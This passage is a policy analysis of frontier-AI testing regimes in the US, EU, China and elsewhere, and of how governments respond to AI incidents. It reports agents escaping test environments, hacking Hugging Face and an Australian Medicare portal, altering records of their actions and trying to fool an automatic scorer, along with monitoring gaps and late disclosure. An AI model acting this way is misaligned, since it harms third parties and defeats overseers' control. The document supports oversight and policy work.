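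If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials choose together. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. For example, if a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone in December, officials could get it on 1 September, about three months before the public.

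The order sets no consequence for a bad test result. Officials can share their assessment and try to persuade the developer, and they have some influence over who gets the model first. Section 3 also bars reading its terms to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

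Trump's executive order is weaker than some of what came before it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, until Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An early, unsigned draft of Trump's order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

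Even so, developers may feel obliged to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that a voluntary scheme tends to become an expected standard of care once most companies join, and that those who stay out may face informal pressure. It added that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can for a federal standard. The order's provision on trusted partners adds to the pressure. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such moves could let the administration punish companies it is in conflict with.

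### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished it and that the White House would meet companies the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

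The order does not specify whether a developer can leave halfway through a test, or whether it can release the model before the result is in. A contract could forbid either, which would make the system less voluntary.

### The export letter of June 2026

The government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not depend on the order. American export law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a law and policy site, said the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and that the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

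The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and calls the step unprecedented. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic had to withdraw the models there as well.

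The legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The company could argue that it exports only the answer, because the software stays on its own computers. The government could reply that a user who can direct a powerful model has most of the benefit of owning it.

The procedure was also minimal. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. In a *letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, lawmakers asked for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever could restore access. They also asked whether the department would send such letters to other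 developers. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued.

Some access had been restored by 27 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had addressed the risks. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a national security review with the company, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

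The American government can stop a release, or at least reverse one, within days and without a published test result. The power is badly suited to the job because it is aimed at foreigners. A company that could verify nationality could have gone on serving Americans, including American criminals. The power probably still affects how developers respond to informal requests. OpenAI knew what a refusal might lead to when it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

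### California and New York

State laws put more pressure on developers to test their own models than on governments to test them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by disclosing that no outsider tested the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. These laws matter in Washington mainly because several federal bills would override them.

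### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places the first duty to test on the developer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole European market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

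Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages:

- It can request documents and information, including the developer's own test results.
- If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's normal connection or by deeper means, including the source code. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can trigger such an evaluation.
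- It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Before that, it may open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose these fines for refusing access or withholding information, as well as for breaking the safety rules. The fines make European testing compulsory in a way that British and American testing is not.

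The powers were only four months old in early December 2026. A case that moves from a document request to an evaluation, a dialogue and an order could easily take longer, so there is no settled practice to judge the powers by. Developers that released models before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's main weakness is that it largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office will usually encounter a dangerous model after customers have it. The Office's powers work well against a closed model, which the developer can switch off in Europe, but a recall order achieves much less once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

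### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release, but its tests are mainly for a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

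The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The assessor follows technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. The assessor prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of business secrets and violations of privacy.

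The assessor draws at least 1,000 of those questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model is also tested on two further sets of at least 500 questions. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which it should answer. The second set stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

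Officials then check the filing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration were testing companies' models with their own questions. If officials are not satisfied, the service cannot legally launch. Authorities can later inspect a service, demand details of its training data and suspend it. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

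A pass mark of 90 per cent suits a test of ordinary content, where officials care about how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer. It would make no sense for weapons, because it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 and a single working recipe could be a disaster. The 31 risks also do not include skill at hacking or designing pathogens. The Chinese system shows that a state can require a large industry to test models before release without stopping its growth, but it is poor evidence about whether such a system can detect the dangers that UK AISI tests for.

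### The American proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace the voluntary arrangements. The table applies the same questions to the main ones.

| Proposal | Must the developer submit the model? | When? | Who tests? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes | Before first release and after substantial changes | NSA | Release generally waits until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
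| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Before deployment | Department of Energy | No automatic ban; the fines punish refusal to take part |
| Cantwell framework | Yes | Continuously | Government and private testers | Undecided |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under discussion | Not public | In dispute | The government could block release |
| FRONTIER Act | Not to a government tester | Continuing assessments | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary could suspend the model in an emergency |
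| Anthropic's draft bill | Not to a government tester | Regular reviews | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge could halt the model |

**The American AI Security Act** would do most to make Trump's order binding. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA their model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark covers only cyber. The NSA would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reported that it could extend this only once, by another 30.

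According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about clearances, but his argument about capacity is weaker because nobody has said how many people the NSA could spare for the work.

The 2025 **Hawley-Blumenthal bill**, S. 2938, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

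The bill's stated purpose, in the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress empirical data for later regulation. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests. The minimum fine would not deter a large company. One with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, a hundred times the minimum fine. The bill would also forbid companies that refuse to take part from deploying their systems, which is a more serious threat.

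The two senators asked for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

**Senator Maria Cantwell's framework**, published on 7 October, sets out principles but has no legal text. NIST would write the safety standards, government and private testers would apply them continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. An aide to her committee suggested a sensible division of labour in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), with national security experts testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers could check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The aide left enforcement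 for later talks but mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

**The Senate draft** would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft came from talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

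The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies on audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm's survey also covers a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes, and Senator Mark Warner's plan for a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists.

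Anthropic's own draft bill sets the highest bar for stopping a release. The government could halt a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after what happened to it in June.

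### Which models are covered?

Legislators can define a covered model by the amount of computation used to train it, its abilities or the company behind it. The amount of computation is the easiest to check. A common estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ calculations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³), just over the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. A model a tenth of that size, trained on the same text, would be just over the European threshold.

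A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so everyone knows early whether the rule applies. But the rule misses capable models trained efficiently, and it will cover more harmless ones as computing gets cheaper.

A threshold based on ability, like the NSA's, is tied directly to the danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs a test. The executive order relies on the developer to ask, which works only with developers that want to know. Anthropic's proposal is based on size instead, and would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Start-ups would therefore be exempt even if their models were dangerous.

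The best rule would probably combine the first two. A training threshold could determine which developers have to submit a model for a short test, and the result could determine which of them face a full review.

### What happens when time runs out?

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government fails to finish the review on time. American drug law has a similar rule for clinical trials, which a company can start 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. But the company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if its review is late.

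Allowing release by default protects developers from a slow or understaffed office, and from officials who want to block a model without giving a reason. It also makes the review most likely to fail when several models arrive together, as they did in September 2026. The NSA would then have to choose which one to let through without a finished test.

The review period should start only when the testers have working access and complete information. If it starts when the developer files its first form, the developer can use up the time by sending documents late.

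The other default, no release without approval, would need a much larger testing staff. The maximum of 60 days is long by the industry's standards. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. A law that requires a new review after every "substantial" change also needs to define "substantial", because developers modify released models all the time.

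### Who can appeal?

The Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could block a release. The order matters because a model can lose much of its commercial lead during a long case, and because the side that has to go to court carries the burden of proof.

A judge who had to apply Anthropic's threshold might refuse to stop a release even with strong test results. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the target was a simulated company with no security team. The developer's lawyer could fairly argue that this proves the model's ability but does not prove a near-term risk of $1 billion in damage.

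In Europe, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. Anthropic had much less protection against the June letter, because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions. A workable American law would let the government suspend a release immediately for a short, fixed period, then require it to justify the suspension to a judge. The judge would need to see classified test results in private, because a company could hardly contest a secret benchmark otherwise.

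### Use inside the company

Most of these rules begin to apply when a model leaves the company. The executive order counts time back from a model's release to trusted partners. The EU's AI Act largely excludes models used only for internal work that isn't essential to serving customers, and the Chinese measures exempt systems the public can't use. None of them would clearly have required a review before the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

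The FRONTIER Act is the clearest exception, because the commerce secretary's emergency orders could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. But the secretary would first need to know about the danger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Those requirements would give officials some of that information. Audits and reports are a better fit here than a licence, because developers produce new checkpoints constantly and government review of every internal model would be impractical.

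### Open weights and foreign developers

A review of an open-weight model has to come before publication. Cantwell's framework would require NIST's standards to cover open-source models. The EU exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk. American export controls are of little use here because they generally don't cover technology that is already public.

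The United States also can't make a company in Beijing hand over a model early. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private companies and criminals could still use the models. Testers can at least download such models the day they are published and warn people, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

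European and Asian developers might accept American tests to reach American customers, but Ropes & Gray expects that handing models to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in their home countries. A civilian tester such as NIST would be easier for them to accept than the NSA.

### Congress in December 2026

None of the American proposals was law in early December. The current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027. Bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

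Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. They will also need the signature of a president who has called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

Lawmakers have not agreed on which core ideas to pursue, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The leading ideas include continuous independent evaluation, federal safety standards and compulsory incident reports. AP also lists goals from the White House's March 2026 proposals, such as protecting children and preventing censorship, but testing frontier models is not among them.

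Some Republicans may still be open to a deal. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Cruz hopes both parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. He objected to the proposed select committee because it would take AI away from his own committee. Incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there for the same reason.

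The hardest issue to negotiate is whether federal law should override state AI laws. Companies and many Republicans want one national rule, and the Senate draft would have overridden state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes.

A modest law is more likely to pass than one that lets the government block models. In June Trahan and Obernolte published a broader draft that would write the American testing centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about ten times its present budget, though Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Cantwell had already joined Todd Young,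 a Republican senator, on a bill that would also write the centre into law. Under both bills the centre's standards would be voluntary, so it could not require developers to submit models.

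## What does a government do when an AI system causes an incident?

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer had yet used, so a review before release would have come too late. After an incident, someone has to find out what happened, stop it and warn the people affected. No country seems to have put one body in charge of all three tasks. The work falls to the developer, the victim's security staff, the national cyber agency, the police and sometimes the testing institute.

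### The stages of a response

The table sets out who can act at each stage under present arrangements, and what a government's AI testers could add.

| Stage | Who can act now | What a technical AI team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, the victim and outside researchers | Knowledge of how particular models tend to behave |
| Report | The developer or the victim, mostly by choice | A contact who understands the report and knows who else needs it |
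| Triage | The national cyber agency | A view on whether the source is a criminal, a customer's agent or a test gone wrong |
| Containment | The developer, by stopping the model, and the victim, by closing its systems | Advice on what the agent may have left behind elsewhere |
| Notice to victims | The developer, or the cyber agency if it knows who they are | A search of the logs for victims the developer has missed |
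| Preserving evidence | The developer and the victim, or the police with a court order | A list of what to keep, including the exact model version, prompts and settings |
| Investigation | The developer and anyone it invites, or the police if they suspect a crime | Running the same model again in a sealed copy of the original setting |
| Publishing lessons | The developer, the victim and any invited investigators | An account that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of facts |
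| New tests | Developers and testing institutes | Tests for the behaviour that the incident revealed |

Triage is harder than for an ordinary hack because the victim sees an intruder on its network but can't easily tell whether a person sent it. If a criminal did, the police need to find that person, but if the intruder is an agent that escaped from a test, the quickest remedy is to call the developer, which can switch it off.

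Switching the agent off may not end the incident. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data. Someone had to find those accounts and tell the service owners.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI gave an internal agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in California), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100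 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates (84 counting from the American date). OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for about the first 54 days, then knew for at least 29 more before it told the Australian government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

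The government then caused further delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. The institute could have helped Services Australia question OpenAI about the model if it had been told sooner.

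The damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, and the government has reported none either. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. But an agent that had copied medical records would have had the same 83-day head start.

### What the October hearing established

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

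Kwon gave two reasons for the late notice. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. Both are common instincts in security teams, so they are likely to recur elsewhere. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to notify people even with only partial information.

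He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This may be the most important fact from the hearing, because it means the victim could not rely on its own defences to start a response. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

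OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data. The review was using around 7,000 processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. A government technical team could not repeat such a review from outside, but it could check a sample and ask how the company had searched the rest.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. The week before, the company had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One fast report is encouraging but doesn't show that the new monitoring catches most cases. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case. Both companies said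 they would welcome compulsory reporting.

The government had by then set up a task force to look for gaps in the law. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not been, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time. It also promised a new AI safety regulator that could evaluate models itself.

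The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. An investigation might not have led to charges, since the agent seems to have broken no existing law. The review asked officials to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the intrusion, with the help of AI tools. Its staff shut the attackers out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. By then it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

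On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, that staff found evidence the next day that the company's own agents were responsible, and that OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. Its statement that day credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team had discovered the link to OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack.

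OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

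### Who investigated, and what they could see

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the agents did on its own servers. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the data contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A government response team should expect the same problem and choose a suitable model in advance.

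OpenAI could see everything on its own side, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account of the incident. OpenAI's report covered the whole period from May. The report left out the exact prompt the agents had received, but OpenAI did find that they behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to work on it.

OpenAI let three invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the logs only in its offices and only from 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's chief scientist said the AI models the researchers used to read the transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

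Even so, the outsiders, METR and Redwood, corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said that the agents did it to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were working on. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept their solutions as honest. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have removed that motive.

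The outsiders could not examine how the agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought that part probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked in July for independent researchers to receive the complete records. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

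Public authorities played little visible part in this. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, but no American agency seems to have published findings, and any work by the government's testing centre is not public. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

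### What the reporting laws require

Some reporting duties do exist. The table gives the main ones for frontier models, taking New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| Text | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a police or public safety body for the 24-hour report |
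| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same events | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
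| EU code of practice | The Act's list, with serious cybersecurity breaches named separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The same |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the threshold is very high for everything except deception. Of the four texts, only the European code has a category that plainly describes a hack. Developers sign the code voluntarily, but the underlying duty in the Act is legally binding.

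The next table applies the deadlines to the two cases, counting from the day OpenAI knew. It treats the New York law as if it had already been in force.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew | By 12 August | 20 July |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not reportable; otherwise 27 August | Arguable; 4 August |
| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not reportable; otherwise 15 August | Arguable; 23 July |
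| EU code | Doubtful; otherwise 17 August | Arguable; 25 July |
| What OpenAI did | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September | Went public on 21 July |

Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare case, the losses were far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The European duty probably doesn't apply either, because the model was unreleased and the data belonged to Australia. If one of these laws had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it two to four weeks sooner. The report would have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU, who would then have had to decide to tell the Australian government.

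It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. The agents escaped their test environment and changed records of their own actions, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its controls. SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that nobody has shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was generally available by then, which strengthens the case for reporting under European law, although the agents ran a version with fewer safeguards.

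Even if all these duties had applied, OpenAI's public statement would have met every deadline. The delay in July came before the company knew about the incident, as did the first 54 days in the Medicare case. A deadline that starts at discovery can favour a company that doesn't look hard for incidents. It needs to come with a duty to monitor agents, and perhaps with penalties for failing to notice what a competent company would have noticed.

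Australia's government is considering six duties for AI developers, including maintaining security controls throughout development, reporting incidents quickly and allowing independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. The government had not set the reporting deadline when it announced the plan.

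A government also has to decide how minor an incident can be before it no longer requires a report. The probing of Hugging Face in May caused no known breach, so none of the existing texts would clearly have covered it, yet it was the warning that might have prevented the July attack. In May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents at the major developers acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping a test environment or inventing results. A broad duty to report would bring in many such cases, and OpenAI alone would have filed more than 100 reports in 2026. Requiring only short reports for near misses, and full reports for actual intrusions, would keep the work manageable.

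### Plans for the next incident

As of October 2026, Britain had promised incident procedures but not yet developed them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said they would cover incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected, The Tribune reported. He referred to the Australian case in the same speech. UK AISI's own agents reached real people in July, and an institute should not lead the investigation of its own mistake, so the new National Agentic Security Unit will need a clear division of work with UK AISI.

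Britain has made more measurable progress in fixing the security weaknesses that AI agents exploit. Narayan said two pilots had used frontier AI to find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that the government's monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. These are the government's own figures, but the work they describe helps defend against both human and AI attackers.

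Australia had a general plan before the Medicare breach. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* names the national crisis management framework as its preparation for AI incidents. Such a framework helps ministers coordinate once they know there is a crisis, but in September news of the breach took nine days to reach them.

**The American clearinghouse** deals with software flaws. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that groups don't duplicate or disrupt each other's work, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which fixes should go out first.

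The clearinghouse is needed. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The clearinghouse could also have handled the previously unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, which OpenAI reported directly to the software's maker. But the order gives the clearinghouse no role in tracing or stopping an agent, or in warning the people the agent has reached.

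Another part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies more easily to someone who deliberately uses AI to break in than to a developer whose AI agent does so without being instructed to.

**The US-China channel** is meant for incidents that cross borders between rivals. The United States announced it on 25 September, along with a regular dialogue on AI, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, the Chinese government could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. An early message could prevent that, but only if the developer had already noticed the breach and told the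 US government. In the Medicare case, such a message would have come almost two months late at best, and China might reasonably doubt that a hack was an accident if it was told so long afterwards.

### An investigation board

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them, and could run the models involved and analyse the training data. They would ask whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together, and whether something in their training had taught them to.

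METR addressed the proposal to companies, so access would still depend on an invitation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can go to the site, take the flight recorders and demand the manufacturer's records without being invited. It is separate from the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA too. Its job is to find the cause and recommend changes. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses a little more willing to talk.

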